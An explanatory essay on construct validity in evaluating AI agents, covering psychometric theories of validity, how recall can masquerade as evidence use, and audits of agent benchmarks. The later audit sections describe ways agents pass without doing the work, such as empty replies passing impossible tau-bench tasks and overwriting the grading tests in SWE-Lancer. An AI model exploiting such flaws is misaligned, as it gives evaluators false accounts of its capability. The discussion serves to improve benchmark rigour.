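# Construct validity for AI agent capabilities: inferring competencies from behaviour

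## What construct validity is, and what accuracy leaves out

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of attributes such as anxiety and intelligence. People who evaluate AI systems now have the same problem. When a system answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, someone may conclude that it can reason, or that it makes good use of evidence. That conclusion needs further support because it also covers questions that were not in the set.

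The problem is harder with AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine or a data analysis program, and reads their results until it finishes a task. It can therefore reach a correct answer in more than one way, and we can rarely tell from the answer alone which way it used.

### One agent and one question

Suppose someone asks a search agent which city the architect of the Sydney Opera House studied in. The language model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (Anthropic also uses the term "agent harness"), supplies the prompt, passes the model's search requests to a search engine and feeds the results back. The agent searches for the building, learns that Jørn Utzon designed it, searches for Utzon, finds Copenhagen in a biography and answers "Copenhagen". The trace is the record of the run, made up of the written reasoning,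 tool calls, tool results and final answer. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for search agents, similarly splits traces into reasoning, search, evidence and answer steps.

The answer is correct, but it is unclear what the agent has shown. The model's training data very likely included Utzon's biography, so it may have been able to answer before the first search. Or perhaps it found only that Utzon was Danish and guessed the capital. A grader who sees only "Copenhagen" cannot tell these cases from one in which the agent searched for Utzon's biography and found the answer there.

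Evidence use is a construct, an attribute that is defined by a theory and cannot be observed directly. It is also a competency, a construct that describes what an agent can reliably do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. The range is part of the definition, so using web pages to answer short factual questions and using a spreadsheet to test a hypothesis may well be different competencies. An evaluator can observe indicators, which are features of behaviour that count as signs of the competency. Opening the biography before answering is one indicator, and giving an answer that matches a sentence in the biography is another. Neither is conclusive. For example, an agent can open a page and not use it.

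For some tasks, an evaluator can skip most of this inference and check the outcome directly. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. An agent's use of evidence leaves no such record, so the evaluator has to infer it from the trace or from how the agent's answers change across conditions.

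### Attributes with no agreed criterion

Psychologists once hoped to avoid inferences of this kind. The standard way to check a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester cared about. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks cares about job performance, so the test is good enough if its scores predict who will do the job well. Alternatively, a tester could define the full set of relevant items, such as the words a pupil should be able to spell, and sample from it.

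Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it, and found that the existing methods of validating tests did not cover every case. The hard cases included projective techniques such as the Rorschach inkblots, which clinicians used to infer hidden features of personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), both members of the committee, imagined checking whether a patient who counts the dots in a certain figure is "compulsively rigid" by comparing the result with a psychiatrist's rating. In their example, the psychiatrist rated one patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the psychiatrist's rating is just one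 more indicator and may be no more valid than the test.

They proposed instead to treat the attribute as a construct, state what people who have it should do in various situations, and check those predictions against many kinds of data. Suppose a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. A correlation with other people's ratings of the students' tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aims would count against the ambition interpretation. The evidence always bears on a particular inference, as Cronbach and Meehl wrote: "One does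 not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Many psychologists adopted this approach, though Denny Borsboom and others have defended a rival account of validity.

Agents' use of evidence looks a lot like compulsive rigidity in this respect. An expert could read the trace and usefully rate how well the agent used its sources, but the expert would also be relying on indicators.

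### Why a consistent score can still mislead

Reliability is different from validity. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines the reliability of test scores as their consistency across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters. Reliability in this sense is a property of the measure, so a very consistent test might show that an agent does not use evidence reliably. Validity requires some reliability, because scores that vary at random cannot track any attribute well, but scores can be consistent without measuring the intended attribute.

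The mathematics makes the reason clear. In classical test theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error:

*X* = *T* + *E*

A "true score" (*T*) need not be the true amount of the construct. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that *T* is just the average of the observed scores over repetitions of the measurement. Anything that shifts a score the same way every time is included in *T*, whether or not it is related to the construct. The reliability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from *T*.

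In an invented example, differences in evidence use among a group of agents contribute 4 units of variance and random error contributes 2, so reliability is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the agents also differ in how many answers they have memorised, and this adds another 4 units unrelated to evidence use, reliability rises to 8/10. But the share of the variance that reflects evidence use falls from 67% to 40%. Lee and Harris make the same point about bias in general. It can lower validity without lowering reliability, and a reliability coefficient that includes the variance of the bias goes up.

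What counts as a repetition also matters. Lee and Harris stress that no single definition is correct and that the investigator must choose one to suit the intended use of the scores. Running an agent ten times on the same hundred questions will expose lucky guesses, because luck varies between runs, but not memorised answers, which tend to recur. New questions would be better at exposing memorisation, provided the agent has not memorised their answers too.

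### Too narrow, or contaminated

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two major threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out part of what the construct covers. For example, a search benchmark might contain only questions whose answers each appear on a single page, and no pages that disagree. An agent could get full marks on it and still be very bad at weighing conflicting sources or noticing that the evidence it needs is missing.

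Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of how well people interpret data. Its scores reflected both reasoning skill and a tendency to choose "probably true" over "certainly true", regardless of what the item was about.

Influences irrelevant to the construct can lower or raise scores. A grader that accepts only the exact string "Copenhagen" will fail an agent that answers "København", and a scaffold that cuts off long pages may remove the passage the agent needed. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, arises when some test takers are already familiar with the material, such as a reader who knows the passage in a comprehension test or a musician who has practised the piece set in a sight-reading exam. A search agent that already has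 the answer in memory has the same advantage.

Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on the construct, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematics could contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of some broader mathematical ability. Likewise, memory is a legitimate part of "answering questions correctly" and is a contaminant only when the claim is about using evidence.

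### The same 80% from two different agents

In an invented example, two search agents each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Agent A finds all 80 answers in the evidence it retrieves. Agent B recalls 60 answers from training and finds 20 of the other 40 in the evidence.

| | Recalled | Found in evidence | Accuracy | Expected on questions neither has memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 80 of 100 | 80% | about 80% |
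| Agent B | 60 | 20 of 40 | 80% | about 50% |

The general relation is simple. Let *m* be the share of questions that an agent answers correctly from memory, and *e* its success rate with evidence on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then

*a* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*e*

That is one equation with two unknowns. An accuracy of 80% fits *m* = 0 with *e* = 0.8, *m* = 0.6 with *e* = 0.5, and even *m* = 0.8 with *e* = 0, which describes an agent that never gets anything from its sources. Asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate of *a* more precise but doesn't help separate *m* from *e*.

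Lucky guesses can inflate accuracy further. Suppose the questions were multiple choice with four options, and Agent B guessed whenever it found nothing. It would need to find only about 13 answers to get 20 of the 40 right, since guessing on the other 27 would add about 7 more. It would then have used evidence to answer only about a third of the questions correctly.

Training can also raise accuracy without changing evidence use. If Agent B's developer trained it on 20 more of the test's answers, *m* would rise to 0.8 and, with *e* still at 0.5, accuracy would rise to 90%. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about people, arguing that coaching that improves test taking but not school performance shows that the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

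The forecasts of 80% and 50% hold only if new questions are about as hard to research as the ones behind each estimate. Agent B's 50% comes from the 40 questions it had not memorised, which may be the obscure ones, while Agent A's 80% covers all 100. If A found 56 of the 60 well-known answers and only 24 of the 40 obscure ones, the expected scores on new obscure questions would be 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points rather than 30. Forty questions is also a small sample, and a rough 95% interval for Agent B's rate runs from 35% to 65%. Splitting the score by route is still an improvement, but the agents' research rates need to be compared on similar questions.

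Wrong answers can also have different causes. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) lists several possible ones, including missing knowledge, a misread task and poor calibration (confidence that does not match the chance of being right), and points out that a single accuracy score obscures them. A better search engine may fix Agent A's 20 failures if they come from bad search results, but it won't help if the agent had the right pages and misread them.

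The problem extends beyond question answering. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that evaluators have treated several kinds of score as interchangeable measures of "success", even though the quality of an agent's work has three parts, which are whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action.

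Traces may not show which agent is A and which is B, even though Cronbach and Meehl counted watching the process of performance among the best informal ways to learn what a score reflects. Agent B may run searches on all 100 questions, including the 60 it could answer without them. Researchers have measured recall in real models more directly, by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes to match.

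### When accuracy is enough

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, from claims about a criterion, by which it means anything directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. If a claim is only about the criterion that the evaluator measured, construct validity is trivially satisfied. The test still has to cover the relevant kinds of question (content validity), and the result still has to hold in the setting where people will use the system (external validity).

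Suppose a company wants an agent to answer customers' questions about its products, and tests two agents, A and B, on a fair sample of the questions customers actually send, with the same tools and documents. If both score 80%, the company has no reason on this evidence to prefer A, and B may be faster. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for this case, noting that when a test is a work sample, the behaviour in it "may be an end in itself".

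In a middle case, accuracy on one task is used to predict accuracy on another. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook problems in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Researchers can check the textbook claim by measuring whether accuracy on Olympiad problems predicts accuracy on textbook problems. If it does, the prediction is useful even if people disagree about what "mathematical reasoning" means.

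When the company revises its manuals, Agent B may keep giving the old answers from memory. The company could retest both agents after every revision, and accuracy alone would then reveal the problem. If it can't afford to do that, or needs to know before a revision which agent will still answer correctly, it needs an estimate of how well each agent uses evidence, which the 80% accuracy score does not provide.

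## Defining a competency before measuring it

An estimate of how well an agent uses evidence depends on what "uses evidence" means, and sensible people can disagree about that. Suppose an evaluator edits the biography page so that it says Jørn Utzon studied in Oslo. The agent opens the page and still answers "Copenhagen". One evaluator counts this as a failure because the answer ignores the page. Another counts it as good judgement because the page was wrong and the agent gave the correct answer anyway. If a test rewards agents for following the page, the first evaluator will conclude from a high score that an agent uses evidence well, while the second will suspect that it accepts whatever it reads.

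Cronbach and Meehl described the same deadlock over a test of aggressiveness. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that the test works may convince the first that it doesn't. So anyone who proposes a test has to state the theory behind the construct clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Psychologists disagree about what else validity requires, and the three main accounts set quite different standards for claiming that an agent can use evidence.

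### Meaning from a network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl held that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called an interlocking set of such laws a nomological network. Some laws connect a construct to something observable, while others connect two constructs or two observables. The laws can be statistical, so "agents that use evidence well usually report when they can't find an answer" would qualify. At least some of the laws must involve observables, or no result could count against the network.

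Their example of how a network grows is temperature. People first judged it by touch. Mercury thermometer readings agreed roughly with touch, but observers using the thermometer agreed well with one another, and it also revealed more regular patterns, such as nearly constant melting points. Later the kinetic theory explained why heat makes mercury expand. By then touch, the original criterion, had become a minor and fallible indicator. Evaluators might likewise start with expert judgements of agents' traces and later overrule them when a better measure disagrees.

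A good network also supports predictions about very different behaviours. Psychologists developed one scale of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, on hospital patients with a diagnosis of psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters, and professional actors also scored high. Clinicians who knew the scale could predict both results, even though it is hard to think of one observable behaviour that the two groups share. Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to diverse successful predictions like these than to several similar ones.

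On this account, before claiming that an agent can use evidence, an evaluator must write down how evidence use relates to other things, such as reading comprehension and recall, and then show that the scores fit those relations. The evaluator doesn't have to say what inside the model is responsible. But the construct is only as definite as this network of relations. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was, because they had not discovered all the laws involving it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use networks to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

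### An argument from the score to a decision

Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. Scores depend on the test-taker and the context as well as the test, so the same score may mean different things for students and language models.

Messick's judgement also covers the consequences of using the test, though a bad consequence does not always count against validity. Suppose a company drops an agent because of a low score. The developer's lost sale counts against the test if the score was low because the grader rejected "København", but not if the agent really does misread manuals.

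The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed this approach into a procedure. The evaluator writes out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the observed performance to a conclusion and a decision, then checks whether they are complete, coherent and plausible. For a search agent they might run as follows:

- The raters scored these traces correctly.
- The agent would get a similar score on other questions of this kind.
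- The score reflects use of the retrieved pages and not recall.
- An agent that uses retrieved pages well will cope when the company revises its manuals.
- The company should therefore choose this agent.

Each step needs its own support, and a company that has only checked whether its raters agree has supported only part of the first step. Messick did not require any one kind of evidence. An evaluator who can't run a particular study can rely more on other evidence, as long as the whole argument is still compelling.

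This is very useful for anyone who has to make a decision, but the third step relies on the phrase "use of the retrieved pages" without defining it. The evaluators who disagreed about Oslo could both write down that step and still disagree. Cizek also objects, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, that the concept of validity is too broad because it has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and for what people do with it. A score could measure evidence use very well and still give the company no reason to buy the agent, for instance because a cheaper one is good enough.

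### An attribute that causes the scores

The causal account of validity is simpler, but it is harder to show that a test meets it. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because heat makes mercury expand, even if nobody has ever correlated its readings with anything. If an attribute doesn't exist, no test can measure it, however well the scores fit a theory.

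Whether a test is valid in this sense doesn't depend on whether anyone has good evidence for its validity. Borsboom and colleagues nearly reversed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, concluding that validation research should study the processes by which an attribute affects test scores rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

Before saying that a test measures how well agents use evidence, an evaluator would need to show that agents differ in some such attribute and that these differences cause the differences in scores. If an evaluator replaces a passage and the agent's answer changes, that supports only the weaker conclusion that the passage affected the answer. One agent may follow the new passage because it reads carefully, and another because it copies whatever text comes last in its prompt. Both would get the same score, and the score might not reflect any single attribute.

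### Whether correlations are enough

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the three accounts and argues that the network account suits language models best. The objection to the causal account is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the parts of a model that produce particular behaviours. Freiesleben notes that they have mainly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers, which are far from a mechanism for reasoning in general.

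If a defender of the causal account equates a capability with the behaviour itself, Freiesleben argues, the causal claim disappears, because a model's good behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its good behaviour on another. Freiesleben also objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what a complex construct means. He notes that Kane himself held that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

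The argument against the causal account is mostly about the burden of proof. Borsboom could agree that nobody has found a mechanism for reasoning and conclude that nobody has yet shown a reasoning benchmark to be valid. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because words for capabilities help people describe and predict what models do. That is a fair reason to keep the words, but Freiesleben also warns that people understand "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and may then infer much more than the benchmark supports.

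Borsboom's main objection to networks is that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Suppose a theory predicts that evidence use correlates with reading comprehension and with admitting when an answer is missing, and a new test of evidence use correlates at 0.7 with both. If larger models do better at nearly everything, a vocabulary test might produce the same two correlations, and so match the theory without measuring evidence use.

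Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce observable, systematic correlations, so a match with the network is at least a necessary condition. If there is no such structure, a match still partly justifies borrowing the vocabulary of human psychology. In the first half of this reply, Freiesleben in effect concedes most of Borsboom's point, because the vocabulary test also meets the necessary condition. That condition may also be slightly too strong, since Cronbach and Meehl noted that two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, long answers might score well with a rater who likes detail but fail with a grader that requires an exact match.

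Freiesleben has a better answer to another of Borsboom's complaints, that few if any terms in psychology have a network detailed enough to define them. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, but evaluators can easily run the same model on more benchmarks. The number of models is a tighter limit because many agents share a base model, so fifty agents may provide much less information than fifty unrelated ones. Extra benchmarks help most when they add predictions that rival explanations get wrong. For example, if a benchmark were really a vocabulary test, it would probably fail a prediction that its scores have *no* relation to vocabulary after controlling for general ability, or a prediction about what happens when the evaluator changes a page.

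The other difficulty is interpreting a failed prediction. A prediction follows from several assumptions together, so its failure alone cannot show which of them is wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the study tested the prediction poorly. Freiesleben gives the example of a model that scores extremely high on reasoning but very low on working memory, a pattern that some studies suggest. In humans the two are correlated, so either the benchmarks are bad or the human theory doesn't fit language models.

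Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. Cronbach and Meehl would ask whether the test or the theory has more support and, where neither has much, conclude only that the link between them is undependable. Their rule looks safer here, because the strong support for the theory linking reasoning to working memory comes from studies of people. An evaluator who always blamed the benchmark would protect the theory from contrary results in AI systems, where it has been tested least.

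Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data after the evaluator repairs either side, because the repair may otherwise fit only the quirks of the first sample.

An evaluator can use more than one account, and Freiesleben mentions proposals to treat them as complementary. That seems right for evidence use, where a network can define the term and Kane's procedure can connect the score to a decision. Evidence use is also easier to study causally than most constructs, including a model's morality, because an evaluator can change the evidence directly and observe the effect.

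### How the evidence needed grows with the claim

How much of this work an evaluator has to do depends on the claim. Besides distinguishing criteria from constructs, Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the claim is about what the evaluator measured or something else. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts.

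A claim about accuracy on questions like those in GPQA raises only the usual issues of coverage and setting. Claiming that this accuracy also predicts performance on other scientific questions requires further evidence, such as a correlation with scores on real graduate exams.

A claim that GPQA measures reasoning needs all of this where it is available, and three more things:

- **Structural validity:** the parts of the score relate to one another as the theory of reasoning predicts.
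- **Convergent validity:** the score agrees with other measures of reasoning.
- **Discriminant validity:** the score does not track things that are supposed to be separate from reasoning, such as memorisation.

Salaudeen and colleagues judged the first unclear, the second unverified and the third uncertain, based on the evidence in GPQA's own paper. The benchmark's developers compared models with people who could use Google, which could help separate reasoning from knowledge. But those people also had a time limit, which may have made the test harder for them in ways unrelated to reasoning.

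The same steps apply to a search agent:

| Claim | What the claim is about | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It answers 80% of questions like these | The accuracy that the evaluator measured | A fair sample of questions, and similar results where people will use the agent |
| It will answer customers correctly after the manuals change | A different measurable outcome | Scores that predict accuracy after real revisions |
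| It uses evidence reliably on factual questions | A construct | Agreement with other measures of evidence use, and independence from recall |
| It will therefore weigh evidence well when it analyses data | A second construct | All of the above for the first construct, and support for a link between the two |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of someone who measures scientific reasoning with GPQA and then makes a claim about medical diagnosis. Even a perfect measure of scientific reasoning would not show how it relates to medical reasoning, and only a nomological network could establish that relation. They describe an explicit network for AI constructs as vital and missing, but do not try to build one.

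They also require stronger evidence when the possible harm is greater. A claim about reasoning in medical triage requires strict conditions and independent replication, while one about reasoning in a puzzle game can be accepted on weaker evidence.

### Human constructs or new ones

One way to build the missing network is to start from human psychology. Freiesleben recommends this for reasoning and uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted model of human cognitive abilities with three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, are in the middle, and a general factor at the top accounts for the correlations among these abilities. A reasoning score would then be a weighted average of scores on several kinds of task. It should rise with working memory and, in Freiesleben's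 illustration, be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Freiesleben gives two reasons for starting from an existing theory of reasoning. The theory is mature and well supported, so evaluators would start with definite predictions instead of inventing their own. Using it would also keep the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, which matters if people are going to draw conclusions from the word anyway. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may turn out to be different.

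Tom Sühr and colleagues took the opposite view in a 2025 paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. A good argument for their position is that language models may have memorised many psychological test items in training. Freiesleben acknowledges this problem and cites their paper on it.

New questions would solve that problem but leave a deeper one. The expected correlations come from studies of people and may not hold in systems built so differently. A person who can hold only a few digits in mind will struggle with long arguments, so we have reason to expect working memory and reasoning to be correlated. A language model can have a whole document in its input, so "working memory" may not limit it in the same way. An agent's competency also depends on its scaffold and can change as soon as it gets a new search tool, which has no obvious counterpart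 in theories of human ability.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Freiesleben's point about ordinary meaning is a reason to ask whether an agent's answer rested on what it found, as we would ask of a person. It is a weaker reason to carry over correlations found in humans, which researchers would have to check in agents anyway. Evidence use is also not among the broad abilities that Freiesleben lists from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, so an evaluator would have to write most of its network from scratch.

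### A small network for evidence use

An invented example of such a network covers agents that answer short factual questions with a web search tool and are instructed to answer from the pages they find. This instruction settles the dispute about Oslo, because an agent that answers "Copenhagen" when the page says otherwise has failed. The score being examined, the *trace score*, is the share of runs in which trained raters judge that the answer is based on a passage the agent opened.

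| Evidence use and... | Predicted relation |
|---|---|
| Following an altered passage | Positive. When the evaluator changes the key passage, agents with high trace scores change their answers more often. |
| Accuracy on invented facts | Positive. High scorers do better on questions that no model could have memorised. |
| Admitting that evidence is missing | Positive. When the evaluator removes the key page, high scorers more often report that they found no answer. |
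| Reading comprehension | Positive but far from perfect. An agent can't use a passage it misreads, but it can understand a passage and ignore it. |
| Recall without search | None, among agents of equal general ability. |

The last prediction needs its condition because stronger models may well be better at both recall and evidence use. One way to apply the condition is a partial correlation, which estimates how two measures relate once a third is held constant. Let *S* be the trace score, *R* accuracy without search, and *G* a score for general ability from unrelated tasks. Then

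*r*(*SR*·*G*) = [*r*(*SR*) − *r*(*SG*) × *r*(*RG*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*SG*)²)(1 − *r*(*RG*)²)]

Suppose general ability correlates 0.6 with the trace score and 0.7 with recall. A correlation of 0.42 between the trace score and recall would be no cause for concern, because general ability would fully account for it (0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42), leaving a partial correlation of zero. But if the trace score and recall correlated 0.75, the partial correlation controlling for general ability would be about 0.58. With 40 unrelated agents, the rough 95% interval would be 0.3 to 0.75, so chance would be unlikely to explain the result. It would count against the network even if all four positive predictions had come true.

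A failed prediction would not show what had gone wrong. The trace score may be flawed, because an agent that already knows the answer can search for a page that confirms it, and raters who see the matching passage will give the agent credit. The theory may be wrong, because an agent that knows a lot about architecture will choose better search terms and recognise the right page sooner. Or the study may have failed to control for general ability because its measure of that ability was too noisy.

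The evaluator could check the last explanation with a longer, more reliable test of general ability. To separate the other two, the evaluator could add invented facts to pages on familiar subjects and have the raters score new runs. No agent could recall these answers, but background knowledge would still help with the search. If the link with recall disappeared, the raters had probably been giving credit for remembered answers, and the trace score would need repair. If the link remained, the evaluator would have reason to add a positive relation between knowledge and evidence use to the network. That would change the definition of evidence use, so the trace score would need testing against it with fresh data.

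## Choosing tasks that call for the competency

The network predicts how evidence use should relate to other measures, but an evaluator still has to decide which questions to ask. Suppose the evaluator takes 100 questions from a trivia site. A single page answers 90 of them, and pages disagree on the other 10. An agent that gets 90% of the simple questions and 30% of the conflicting ones right will score 84%. If pages disagree on 40% of the questions users ask, the agent will answer only about 66% of their questions correctly (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30%). The score is misleading, even though every question and grade may be fine, because the test has a smaller share of conflicting questions than users ask.

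To avoid this, the evaluator can start by writing down what makes evidence easier or harder to use. For short factual questions, the list might include whether the answer is on one page or spread over several, whether the pages agree, whether the answer is available at all, and how well known the subject is. With two options for each, there are 16 kinds of situation. The evaluator then samples questions of every kind and weights the results by how often each kind comes up in use:

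score = Σ *w*(*k*) × *p*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the agent's success rate on questions of kind *k*, and *w*(*k*) is that kind's share of real use. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. It lets the evaluator ask extra questions of a rare kind without distorting the total. The extra questions are useful because an agent that gets only 3 out of 10 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%.

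Each question also has to separate agents that use evidence from agents that don't. The evaluator can run an agent without its search tool and set aside the questions it still answers correctly, since it may be recalling or guessing those answers. Finding questions that a good agent would fail is just as important, for instance because the key page has moved or the question can be read two ways. Asking a person to answer with the same tools will catch many of these questions.

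### What benchmark developers do

Many published benchmarks skip some of these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 to select the final 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, how its developers chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed. A second reading of 46 articles gave an average agreement of 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the results don't mean much.

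Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, although the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. The sampling was weaker. In 12.3% of cases, developers relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get, and another 27.0% relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, but 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which developers define a space of tasks and choose deliberately from it, much like the 16 kinds of question above.

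Convenience sampling can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam won't predict how it handles larger numbers.

Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. These figures describe conference papers. Benchmarks that companies release without peer review could be better or worse. The review ends with eight recommendations, which the table applies to a test of evidence use.

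| Recommendation | For a search agent, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Stating whether the agent should follow a page it believes is wrong |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Accepting "København" as well as "Copenhagen" |
| Build a representative set of tasks | Including questions with conflicting or missing evidence |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Reporting which kinds of question the trivia site lacks |
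| Prepare for contamination | Keeping some questions private and checking whether models have seen the others |
| Use statistics to compare models | Giving an interval for each agent's score |
| Analyse errors | Sorting failures into bad searches, misread pages and ignored pages |
| Justify construct validity | Explaining why correct answers to these questions show evidence use |

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to do all of this, but they ask developers to explain what they leave out.

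### How an agent can pass by doing nothing

Reading the article about a benchmark won't reveal every flaw in it, so for *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) also examined the code of ten popular agent benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they suspected. They looked for two properties. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how their developers reported results.

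In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask for a ticket change that the airline's rules forbid, and the agent is supposed to look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. The grader compares the final bookings database with the one that the correct actions would produce. When the agent should refuse, the correct database is unchanged, so an agent that returns empty replies passes without reading the rules or the booking. That agent scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by a much more capable agent based on GPT-4o.

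The same flaw inflates the scores of agents that do try. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 are impossible. An agent that gives up whenever a request looks complicated might complete only 6 of the 31 possible tasks, or 19%. But it would also pass the 19 impossible ones, which would raise its score to 50%. An evaluator could report the two groups separately, or require the agent to name the rule that forbids the change.

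The other flaws vary a lot in size and in direction:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | A perfect score is possible without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input values but not their shapes or memory layouts | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (using websites) | The graders ignore irrelevant extra text and accept some empty replies | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
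| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's score on those tasks understated by 28 points |

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites this audit as evidence that agent scores lose validity before anyone grades a run. That is right, but "seven out of ten" counts benchmarks with at least one flaw. It doesn't mean that 70% of the tasks are flawed or that the scores are off by 70%, as the figures for WebArena show.

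### Which of these flaws people have fixed

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and published a corrected version. They found at least three airline tasks in which the answer key contained no actions even though the agent should have cancelled, changed or made a booking. An agent passed these tasks if it did nothing and failed if it helped the customer. They also added detail to vague instructions. For example, one customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and the grader accepted only one.

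The corrections changed the ranking of models as well as their scores on the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first after the corrections. With only 50 tasks, the original differences could easily be noise, but the 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3-Thinking on the corrected tasks is less likely to be. Part of the general rise may have come from the corrections making the tasks easier rather than fairer, since an agent given complete instructions no longer has to notice that something is missing.

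Princeton HAL's public leaderboard for agents documents similar problems. Its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original tasks, and the leaderboard also offers a version with only the other 26. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, says in its *τ³-Bench* announcement that it has adopted many corrections.

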